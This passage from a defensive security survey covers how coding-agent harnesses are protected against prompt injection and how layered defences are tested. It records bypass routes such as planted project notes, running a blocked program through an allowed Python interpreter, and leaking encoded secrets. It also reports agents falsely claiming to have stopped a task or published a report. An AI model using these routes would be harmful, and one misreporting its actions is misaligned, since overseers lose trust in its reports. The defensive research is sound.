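An agent repairing a test might have a token that gives it access to the whole project and one package registry, and give a subagent a copy restricted to the test folder for ten minutes. Each added restriction has a cryptographic code computed from the previous restriction's code, so the subagent can't remove a restriction without making the token invalid.

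The labels are a form of taint tracking with two scales. One records trust, from "trusted" through "sanitized" and "derived" to "untrusted", and the other records whether data is public or sensitive. Mixed data takes the worse label on each scale. For the failing test, this works as follows:

1. The agent reads the stranger's comment, which makes the session untrusted but public. It may now only inspect local files.
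2. The harness produces a structured summary of the issue, and the label improves to "derived". The agent may edit the project and run tests in isolation, but may not use the network or run arbitrary shell commands.
3. If the agent reads the deployment token, the session becomes sensitive. Arbitrary shell commands and network connections stay blocked, whatever the trust label, until the harness removes the secret or a person lifts the restriction.

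Step 2 makes the design usable, but it is also a weak point, because a summary can repeat the stranger's false rule and still get a better label. Blocking network access limits the harm, but the agent can still write a harmful patch.

The record of shared files lets the labels work across several agents. When an agent writes a file, the file takes on the agent's label, and any agent that reads the file takes on the file's label. Suppose one agent reads the token and writes it in disguised form into a notes file, and a second agent reads the notes and tries to contact an approved website. The harness blocks the connection because the second agent took on the "sensitive" label from the notes, even though it never opened the token's file.

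### The test of ActiveSecHarness

Hegelich and colleagues tested single actions with 252 cases that they wrote themselves, 132 of them attacks and 120 harmless:

| Method | Attacks blocked | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 43.9% | 0% |
| A small language model as judge | 100% | 98.3% |
| Fixed checks, before correction | 93.9% | 0% |
| Fixed checks, after correction | 100% | 0% |

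The correction was five rules written for attacks the checks had missed, so the last row can't show how well the checks handle new ones. The 93.9% is better evidence, but the same people built both the system and the cases. The cases were also prepared descriptions of tool calls, with no live agent for an attacker to mislead.

If a test produces no false alarms in 120 cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a session with 300 tool calls would average about nine mistaken refusals.

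The judge was a 4-billion-parameter model with a simple prompt to answer "block" or "allow". Hegelich and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger model would refuse harmless work far less often. The result is therefore a warning about small judges, but it doesn't show that fixed checks outperform the classifiers in current products.

The second test used 12 attacks and 12 harmless jobs of five steps each. A policy that judged each step alone stopped no harmless jobs but missed 4 attacks. A single taint mark, which blocked edits and tests after the agent had read any outside text, stopped every attack but also 10 harmless jobs. The full set of labels, file records and fixed checks stopped all the attacks and none of the harmless jobs.

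The four missed attacks are weaker evidence for tracking an agent's history than that comparison suggests. Two of them hid something in a file, either an archive entry that would land outside its folder or a program disguised as ordinary data. A check on the file's contents could catch both without any record of the agent's earlier steps. Only the other two, an issue that led to an allowed shell program and a secret passed between two agents, depended on earlier steps. The harmless jobs also had clearly marked points where a label could improve, such as the summary of an issue, and a real repair may not have such clear points.

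### Three configurations for the failing test

Applied to the running example, the order of decisions gives different settings for three jobs. These are worked examples, not measured combinations.

| | Developer's laptop | Unattended build job | Review of an untrusted repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers removed | Deployment token and other keys; pushing and publishing | Project secrets; write access to the repository; the cache shared with releases | All credentials; the repository's own instructions, hooks and settings |
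| Runtime limits | Sandbox required, with no retries outside it; no access to private folders; package downloads only; agent settings read-only | New machine for each job; no network after dependencies are installed; limits on time and spending | Disposable virtual machine; no network for commands |
| Permission rules | Run project edits and tests; ask about build scripts | Run project edits and tests; refuse everything else | Allow reading and isolated tests; refuse everything else |
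| Doubtful actions | Classifier first; developer for anything that leaves the machine | Stop and report the reason | Stop and report the reason |
| Result | A patch for the developer to read | A patch that a separate program submits for review | A plain-text report |

On the laptop, the developer supervises the agent, which the Rule of Two requires if the project is private and the agent reads outside comments. The main remaining risks are a harmful patch that the developer accepts and an upload of private code through an allowed service. The agent may also be able to reach a token held by another program. In tests by Li and colleagues, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, so deploying from a different account or machine is safer. This setup is less convenient because tests that need a live database will fail and the developer has to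 push the fix manually.

Nobody supervises the build job, so it should have at most two of the three properties. It reads code and test output that outsiders may have influenced, and it produces a change, so it can't also have sensitive access. The key that the harness needs to use the model is hard to remove, but a proxy outside the job can hold it and enforce the spending limit.

A harmful patch is again the main remaining risk, so the program that submits patches must not be able to merge them. Anything the job can read may also appear in its published output. The drawback is that the job can't complete a repair that needs a new package or run tests that need credentials, and a job that stops at midnight waits until someone checks it in the morning.

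Before using any of a stranger's code from the untrusted repository, the developer wants to know why it fails its test. The agent has to read hostile text, so it gets no access to anything sensitive and no way to affect important systems. If the harness runs inside the virtual machine, it still needs a connection to the model, but the agent's commands must not be able to use that connection. The developer should copy only the report out of the machine, because a trusted program outside might execute other copied files.

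The report itself can be wrong, because a planted comment could lead the agent to declare the code safe. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the harms that its rule doesn't cover. An attacker could also exploit a flaw in the virtualisation software. The agent has to review the code without the project's own guidance or any dependency that nobody downloaded in advance, and it doesn't produce a ready-made patch.

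### Logs, decoys and recovery

To find out what happened in a session, the team needs a record that the agent can't alter, which rules out the agent's own transcript. Li and colleagues call for an append-only log outside the agent, with each action linked to the input that caused it, so that an investigator could trace a suspicious connection back to the stranger's comment. They list both the log and the links as open problems. Meanwhile, a team can keep the logs from systems outside the sandbox, such as the network proxy and the service that accepts the deployment token.

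Each entry in ActiveSecHarness's log includes a hash of the previous one, so altering or deleting an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. Detecting the removal of the newest entries requires a copy of the latest hash on another machine. The design also encrypts the log's details and keeps the keys outside the project, because a readable log would show an attacker file paths, security rules and the location of credentials. Hegelich and colleagues describe this log but report no test of it against an attacker.

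A fake credential can serve as an alarm. ActiveSecHarness plants files that look like keys but that no task needs. If an agent reads or changes one, or even checks its size or date, the system revokes the agent's permission token and every related token. An ordinary search of the whole project could also set off the alarm, so the decoys need careful placement. Another kind of decoy raises the alarm only when somebody tries to use the credential. This causes fewer false alarms, but by then an attacker has already taken data off the machine.

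After an alarm, the team should first stop the agent's processes from outside. When Li and colleagues told Claude Code to stop a background task, it reported success in all five runs, but the process kept running. Shutting down the whole container or virtual machine avoids relying on the agent's list of tasks. The team should save the logs before deleting the machine.

Rollback restores an earlier state, usually from a commit or a snapshot taken before the session. It has to cover the agent's saved notes and settings as well as the code, or a false project rule can return in the next session. Li and colleagues note that nobody has settled what rollback should mean for effects outside the machine, such as a published package. Actions like publishing therefore need a stricter check beforehand.

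Credentials need revoking, since restoring files doesn't stop a thief from using a copied token. If the token has *L* minutes left when the thief takes it, detection takes *d* minutes and revocation another *r*, the thief can use it for at most

min(*L*, *d* + *r*)

minutes. If the team discovers a night-time theft ten hours later, a one-hour token has already expired, while a permanent one has been usable all night. After revoking a token, somebody should try it and confirm that the service rejects it, as Cline now does. The thief may have used the token to create new keys or change a release workflow, so the team also has to check every key, workflow change and release made since the theft.

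## Testing a layered defence

Nobody has measured how many attacks would get past the three configurations above, so a team that adopts one has to test it on its own tasks. The procedure has six steps:

1. Define the harmful effects and the task's requirements before the first run. For the failing test, harm could mean that the deployment token leaves the machine, that a file outside the project changes, or that the patch contains code that sends data out. The requirements could be that the failing test passes, that the other tests still pass, and that the agent hasn't weakened or deleted any of them.
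2. Check both from recorded files and network logs, not from the agent's account of what it did.
3. Run the same tasks with each protection on and off, keeping every other setting fixed.
4. Try other paths to the same resource. If a rule stops the file tool from opening the token's file, test the shell, a script and an MCP server as well.
5. Let the attacker change the attack after seeing what the protections stop.
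6. Repeat the test after every update to the model, the harness or the settings.

### Checking effects instead of claims

Testers can put a fake token on the machine, with a different value in each run, and replace the attacker's address with that of a server they control. If the token's value appears in that server's log, the token leaked. To detect file changes, they can hash the protected files before and after the run and compare the hashes.

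An agent's own account is poor evidence of what happened in a test. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) describes four runs in which a check blocked the agent's status report and the agent claimed to have published it, although the receiving server had nothing. A defence's log can also mislead, because it may show that a request containing a secret was blocked when the same secret left by another route.

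Even a check of the server's log can miss a leak if the secret is encoded. In another set of runs, Singh and Srinivasa's automatic check found five messages containing an encoded secret, and a later round of decoding found three more. This raised the count of harmful runs for one protection from 2 of 6 to 4 of 6. In later tests, they recorded a result as unknown rather than safe when a log was missing or a protection had malfunctioned.

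A model can judge effects that are hard to check automatically, but its verdicts vary. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports that 4.7% of pairs of identical requests to the same grading model produced different verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded.

Tests also need to measure harm and task success in the same run, because an agent can complete its task and also carry out the attack. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) combines the two in a "Safe-Useful Rate", the share of runs in which the agent completes the task and the attack fails. When users asked agents to run a project's tests, a request close to the running example, the agents completed the task in 68.7% of runs. The attack also succeeded in about half of those runs, so the Safe-Useful Rate was only 34.9%, the lowest for any type of task.

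### HarnessSecurity-Bench: the survey

HarnessSecurity-Bench, which Zhu and colleagues published in October 2026, applies much of this procedure to protections built into coding agents. It starts with a survey of 40 harnesses, 27 open-source and 13 closed-source, to find out which protections exist.

The survey covers ten mechanisms: auto-approval, network isolation, command allow lists, command deny lists, MCP permissions, injection filters, path restriction, read-only mode, project trust and audit logs. Three language models and two researchers independently rated each mechanism in each harness from documentation and, where available, source code. At least three of the five had to agree on a rating, and the researchers settled the 18 cases where there was no majority.

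| Status | Number of the 400 possible implementations |
|---|---|
| On by default, with no simple way to turn it off | 32 |
| On by default, but the user can turn it off | 64 |
| Off until the user enables it | 109 |
| Absent | 83 |
| Unresolved | 112 |

The first three rows add up to 205 confirmed implementations, of which 109 are off by default. Of those 109, 26 are auto-approval, which is safer off because it removes a protection. Among the 175 implementations that aren't auto-approval, 83 (47%) do nothing until someone turns them on. A product's list of security features therefore doesn't show how an ordinary installation behaves.

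"Unresolved" means that the public evidence was insufficient or contradictory, not that the mechanism was missing. Unresolved ratings made up 53% of the ratings for closed-source products and 16% of those for open-source ones. Injection filters were rated unresolved in all 13 closed-source products. Zhu and colleagues ask vendors to publicly describe each mechanism for each version, and to let users see which settings are in force.

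### HarnessSecurity-Bench: the experiment

The experiment tests every mechanism except audit logs, which record actions but do not stop them. It uses 23 coding tasks in six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, gptme and Qwen Code. These six had at most one mechanism absent or unresolved, so they are better documented and equipped than the average product in the survey.

All six ran the same model, GLM-5.2. Zhu and colleagues ran each combination of task, harness and setting ten times, each in a new container, for 2,500 trials in all. The attack success rate here is the share of checks for attack effects that found the effect. Utility is the share of checks on the task's requirements that passed. A trial can include several checks of each kind.

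| Mechanism | Harnesses tested both ways | Attack success, off → on | Utility, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approval | 6 | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Command allow list | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Command deny list | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| MCP permissions | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Injection filter | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |
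| Path restriction | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Project trust | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100.0% → 80.0% |

The table can't be used to rank the mechanisms, because each was tested on its own set of two to four tasks, with its own attacks. Read-only mode, for example, could prevent few attacks, because the attacks on its tasks succeeded in only 8.3% of checks without it.

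With auto-approval off, a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered the harness's permission requests. The 29.2% therefore reflects that model's judgement and how often each harness requested permission, and does not measure how human reviewers would perform. Attack success under review ranged from 0% in Qwen Code to 81.7% in Codex CLI, perhaps because Codex requests permission only when a command needs more than its sandbox allows. In Qwen Code, the reviewer also blocked so much legitimate work that utility was 50.0%, compared with 94.6% with auto-approval. In Claude Code, auto-approval raised attack success from 43.3% to 100% without improving utility.

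With path restriction, attacks succeeded 46.9% of the time overall, but results varied widely between agents. Attack success fell from 100% to 0% in Codex CLI and from 90% to 0% in gptme, but stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code and barely changed in Qwen Code. The attacks used helper programs that wrote or deleted files outside the permitted folders. Codex's sandbox also restricts such programs, whereas a restriction on the agent's file tools alone would not, which may explain the result for Claude Code.

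The effect of MCP permissions depended on the kind of attack. On the two tasks where the attacker needed a tool the agent wasn't supposed to use, attack success fell from 83.3% to 8.3%, and all the remaining successes were in gptme. On the task with poisoned case records, attack success fell only from 81.7% to 77.1%. The false records came through a legitimate tool, and some permitted operations could still change protected data.

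How much utility is lost in read-only mode also depends on the job. On an ordering system that the agent had to modify, utility fell from 82.3% to 24.5%. On an audit, which mostly required reading, it fell only from 54.2% to 50.0%. Read-only mode is therefore a reasonable choice for reviewing an untrusted repository, but it is no use for repairing a test.

The deny list did surprisingly well, given that an attacker can evade this kind of control by rewording a command. One reason is that the test used the same planted instructions whether the list was on or off, so no attacker tried to get round it. Also, the attack on one of its two tasks never succeeded even without the list, so all of the measured benefit comes from the other task. Utility rose because the attack on that task spoiled the agent's legitimate work by putting a signing key into a report, and in two harnesses blocking the attack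 prevented this.

Project trust did little against code that the agent downloaded during the task. In one case, planted text described running the downloaded code as a release check. Marking the project as untrusted left attack success at 100% in Claude Code, Qwen Code and Copilot, and lowered it to 90% in Codex. All of the lost utility came from Gemini CLI refusing to start.

### A blocked installation and an allowed interpreter

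Two of the tasks help to explain the averages. In the first, the agent has to repair a project's list of dependencies and install packages from a registry, and the installation automatically sends data to the attacker. This happened in every Claude Code trial without network isolation. Isolation stopped the data from leaving in every trial, but Claude Code's utility on the task fell from 96% to 76%.

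In the trial that Zhu and colleagues examined, isolation blocked access to the registry, so the package never arrived and the automatic step never ran. The agent's code still passed all four local checks. Across all six harnesses, isolation caused 162 utility checks to fail, 161 of which required a network connection. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with an allow list that included the registry but not the attacker's server. In principle, that would permit the installation and still block the leak, so a team should test it before accepting such a large loss of utility.

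The second case concerns a command allow list in Qwen Code. Planted project notes contained an instruction to run an unauthorised checking program as part of validation. The harness refused to run the program directly, but the list allowed a Python interpreter, which the agent used to run it. The trial passed every check on the task's requirements, and every attack effect occurred. In another trial, the agent met the same requirements without running the program, so blocking it need not have stopped the agent from completing the task.

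An allowed interpreter weakens an allow list in everyday use too, so a test should include attacks that use one. With the allow list on, attack success was 71.7% on the task with an allowed interpreter and 28.3% on the other allow-list task.

### What zero successes can show

Claude Code with network isolation on had no successful attack effects in 40 checks. If the true success rate is *p* and the observations are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* observations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence bound:

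*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The result depends on what counts as one observation:

| One observation is | Number without a success | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A check | 40 | 7.2% |
| A trial | 20 | 13.9% |
| A task | 2 | 77.6% |

The 40 checks came from only 20 trials, with two checks in each. A single blocked connection can make both checks in a trial come out clean, so it is safer to count trials, which gives a bound of about 14%. The trials covered only two tasks, so they provide some evidence about those tasks but very little statistical evidence about how isolation would perform on others.

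Network isolation is still likely to work elsewhere, because a process without a network route can't open a connection for any task. This expectation is based on how isolation is designed, so it holds only if isolation works as intended. In gptme, 2 of 40 checks found an attack effect with isolation on, both in a task where no attack had succeeded with isolation off. Someone would have to trace the connections in those two checks to know whether isolation had failed.

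Showing that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time would take 299 independent trials in which none succeeds. Even then, the bound would apply only to the attacks tested.

Comparisons between two settings are also uncertain. With gptme's injection filter on, successful attack checks fell from 16 to 14 out of 60. If the checks are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19 percentage points to an increase of 12, so the filter may have helped, done nothing or made matters slightly worse. A small effect would not be surprising, because the filter matches recognisable injection phrases and adds a warning, while many of the attacks looked like ordinary project procedures.

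### Varying several layers together

The main gap in HarnessSecurity-Bench is that it changes one mechanism at a time, so it doesn't measure defence in depth. It can show what path restriction does while the other settings stay fixed, but not how much the restriction adds once the network is isolated.

A factorial test does, by running every combination of settings. For the failing test, the team could choose an approval classifier and egress control as the two protections and run the same attacks with neither, with each alone and with both. Let *h*₀ be the share of attacks that cause harm with neither protection, *h*_A and *h*_B the shares with one, and *h*_AB the share with both. If each protection lets through the same fraction of attacks whether or not the other is on, then

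*h*_AB = *h*_A × *h*_B / *h*₀.

Suppose that 80% of attacks cause harm with neither protection, 24% with only the classifier and 16% with only egress control. The formula predicts 4.8% with both. If the team measures 15% instead, the classifier adds almost nothing to egress control, because it misses nearly all the attacks that egress control misses. If the team measures 0%, each protection stops every attack that the other misses. Testing the protections only one at a time can't distinguish these cases, because the first three percentages are the same in both. The team should also measure utility in all four combinations, since two protections can block different parts of a legitimate task.

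Turning each of *k* protections on or off gives 2^*k* combinations to test, which is 8 for three protections and 512 for nine. Running each of the 8 combinations ten times on each of ten tasks takes 800 trials. Trials in HarnessSecurity-Bench average about 14 minutes, so 800 would take roughly 190 hours of agent time, which several machines could share.

With more protections, it takes less work to switch them all on and then remove one at a time. This can mislead when two overlap, because removing either one may change nothing while the other still works. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) therefore also removes overlapping protections in pairs. One pair was a check on the options of version-control commands and a sandbox around the commands, and each stopped something the other could not. Without the sandbox, a program specified by the repository could run, and a comparison command could read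 files outside the project. Without the check, an attacker could change Git's own settings, because Git needs permission to write there. Removing both let five attacks through.

The same method can show which permissions a task needs. *Aletheia* (2026) removes one permission at a time from a sandbox and checks whether the agent can still finish its coding task. It uses the results to find suspicious rules in a repository, and the translation and sandbox runs cost about $0.22 per rule. A team could use the same approach to remove unneeded permissions from its own configuration before an attacker exploits them.

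### A combination that did worse than one layer

Singh and Srinivasa ran something close to a factorial test on a coding agent, using a guard that checks each action the model proposes and a sandbox with no network access. Some legitimate tasks required uploading a report, so in the combined configuration they added a mediator, a program outside the sandbox that sends the requests the guard has approved.

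| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, first test | Harmful attack runs, larger test | Ordinary tasks completed, first test | Ordinary tasks completed, larger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 of 14 | 12 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 6 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 8 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with a mediator | 2 of 14 | 4 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
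| Both, with a mediator that looks for secrets | 0 of 14 | 2 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |

In both tests, the guard and sandbox together allowed more harm than the sandbox alone. The guard approved a request because it went to the right service, without checking whether it contained a secret. The mediator then sent the request from outside the sandbox, which would have blocked it. The counts are small, but the server's logs confirm that the secrets leaked this way.

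A team could easily make the same mistake by adding a proxy or an approved tool to restore a function that the sandbox blocks, which creates a path the sandbox doesn't cover. Testing the guard and the sandbox separately wouldn't reveal this path, because it exists only when they work together.

The last configuration refused any message containing a complete line from a file of secrets. It failed twice, both times on the same task, when the agent sent the secret value without the rest of its line. Singh and Srinivasa then tried a stricter rule that allowed only a few exact messages. It stopped both attacks but also blocked both legitimate reports, because the agent had written the line break in a different form. A version that accepted other forms of line break let both reports through and still stopped both attacks. This result comes from only four runs with one fixed message, and the researchers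 designed the rule after seeing the earlier failure.

The table isn't a clean factorial comparison because the combined configuration also includes the mediator. A follow-up with 80 runs therefore tested SafeAgents (a guard with a scanner and a model as judge) and OpenShell (a sandbox) separately and together. Harm occurred in 10 of 12 attack runs with neither, 4 of 8 with SafeAgents alone, none of 12 with OpenShell alone and none of 9 with both. When the researchers added the mediator, harm occurred in 2 of 7 runs.

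OpenShell alone reduced harm to zero, so the test couldn't show whether SafeAgents added any protection. A useful factorial test needs some attacks that get past each layer when that layer is used alone.

The totals vary because Singh and Srinivasa left 12 runs unscored. In those runs, the judge failed to give a usable verdict, so SafeAgents blocked the action as a precaution. A replay suggested that the judge had used up its output limit while reasoning. Counting these blocks as successes would have credited the judge for blocks that resulted from its own failure. It would also have hidden the risk that the same failure could block legitimate work.

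The study used one agent, one locally run model and two repeats of each condition. Its attacks were handwritten and did not adapt. The study shows that a combination can open a new path but doesn't estimate how often this happens in real products.

### Giving the attacker a fair chance

HarnessSecurity-Bench also used fixed attacks, so its attack success rates could understate what a persistent attacker would achieve. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that earlier results had done so for the defences it examined.

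A test should also use more than one method of attack. In the jailbreak experiments in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the strongest safeguard let through 3% of the attacks found by one search method and 19% of those found by another, which used one-thirtieth of the search budget. Another safeguard blocked every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another. These experiments used older chat models, but test results for a coding agent's filter can depend just as much on which attacks its testers choose.

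The attacker should target the assembled defence as well as each layer. Text written to get past an injection filter may lead to a command that the approval classifier refuses, so breaking each layer separately doesn't prove that one attack can break them all. But an attacker who sees which layer stopped an attempt can keep the part that worked and change the rest.

The tester has to decide what the attacker knows. An outside attacker may get only one try on the real project, but can install the same product, practise against its default settings and post only an attack that worked there. A realistic test would therefore give the attacker a copy of the product, its documentation and a fixed number of practice runs. Testers should report that number, because the success rate is hard to interpret without it.

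### Choosing a benchmark

A team can reuse published attacks instead of writing them all itself. The table below is based on a comparison by Zhu and colleagues. AIShellJack is the set of instruction-file attacks by Liu and colleagues. IssueTrojanBench, RepoGuardBench and CodeIPI use instructions planted in issues or repositories, PoisonedSkills tests malicious skills, and CapScope compares rules for what an agent may do.

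| Benchmark | Harnesses | What the attacker controls | How it detects a successful attack | Measures utility | Switches built-in protections on and off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIShellJack | 2 | Instruction files | Record of actions | No | No |
| QueryIPI | 5 | Tool descriptions | Model as judge | No | No |
| IssueTrojanBench | 3 | Issues, outside services | Final state and record of actions | No | No |
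| Skill-Inject | 3 | Skills | Model as judge | Yes | No |
| PoisonedSkills | 4 | Skills | Record of actions and model as judge | No | No |
| SkillHarm | 4 | Skills | Final state | Yes | No |
| RepoGuardBench | 2 | Repository, instruction files | Final state and record of actions | Yes | No |
| CodeIPI | 1 | Repository | Final state and record of actions | Yes | No |
| RedCode | 3 | The user's request | Final state and record of actions | No | No |
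| CapScope | 1 | Repository, instruction files, tools | Final state | Yes | No |
| HarnessSecurity-Bench | 6 | Everything except the user's request | Final state | Yes | Yes |

HarnessSecurity-Bench has an advantage in the last column because the column covers what that benchmark was designed to measure. Several of the other benchmarks test defences that their researchers added, but the column doesn't count those. SkillHarm is still the better test for a team worried mainly about skills that change between sessions.

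Two more benchmarks follow an attack through the agent's work. *HarnessRisk* (2026) has 128 cases across six phases, from setting up credentials to recovering from an incident. *HarnessSafe* (2026) covers seven harnesses and has 328 cases about risks that persist in an agent's stored material. It records the stage at which each attack stopped, such as reading the material, saving it or asking for authorisation. This is especially useful for testing a layered defence, because two configurations with the same final success rate may depend on different layers. If the model stops nearly every attack, for example, the test has barely exercised the sandbox behind it.

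### Testing again after an update

A defence that works with several models can fail with a new one. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested Memory Sandbox, a defence against planted instructions in an agent's memory. No attack succeeded with eight of the nine models tested. But when the researchers tried the defence with other models, attacks succeeded in 39 of 40 runs with one, 22 with another and 13 with a third.

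Changing the harness can have as large an effect. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026), the same model refused a malicious skill every time in the Hermes agent, but the attack succeeded in 90% and 95% of runs in two other agents. The researchers chose this example for its large difference, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a model's result in one harness may not hold in another.

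After an update, the team should first check which settings are in force, because updates can change defaults, as when auto mode became Claude Code's starting mode. It can then run a short set of tests covering the ordinary tasks, every attack that has succeeded, and every alternative path found so far. Zhu and colleagues recommend repeating such checks whenever the permission settings or the routing of tools change. The team should also rerun the tests after adding a skill or MCP server, because either can give the agent a path that did not exist during the last test.

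The results should record the exact versions of the model and the harness, and the settings. Products that update in the background make this difficult, so a team that relies on its test results should turn off automatic updates and install each new version only after testing it. Security fixes can't always wait for a full factorial test, so the short set should be small enough to run the same day.
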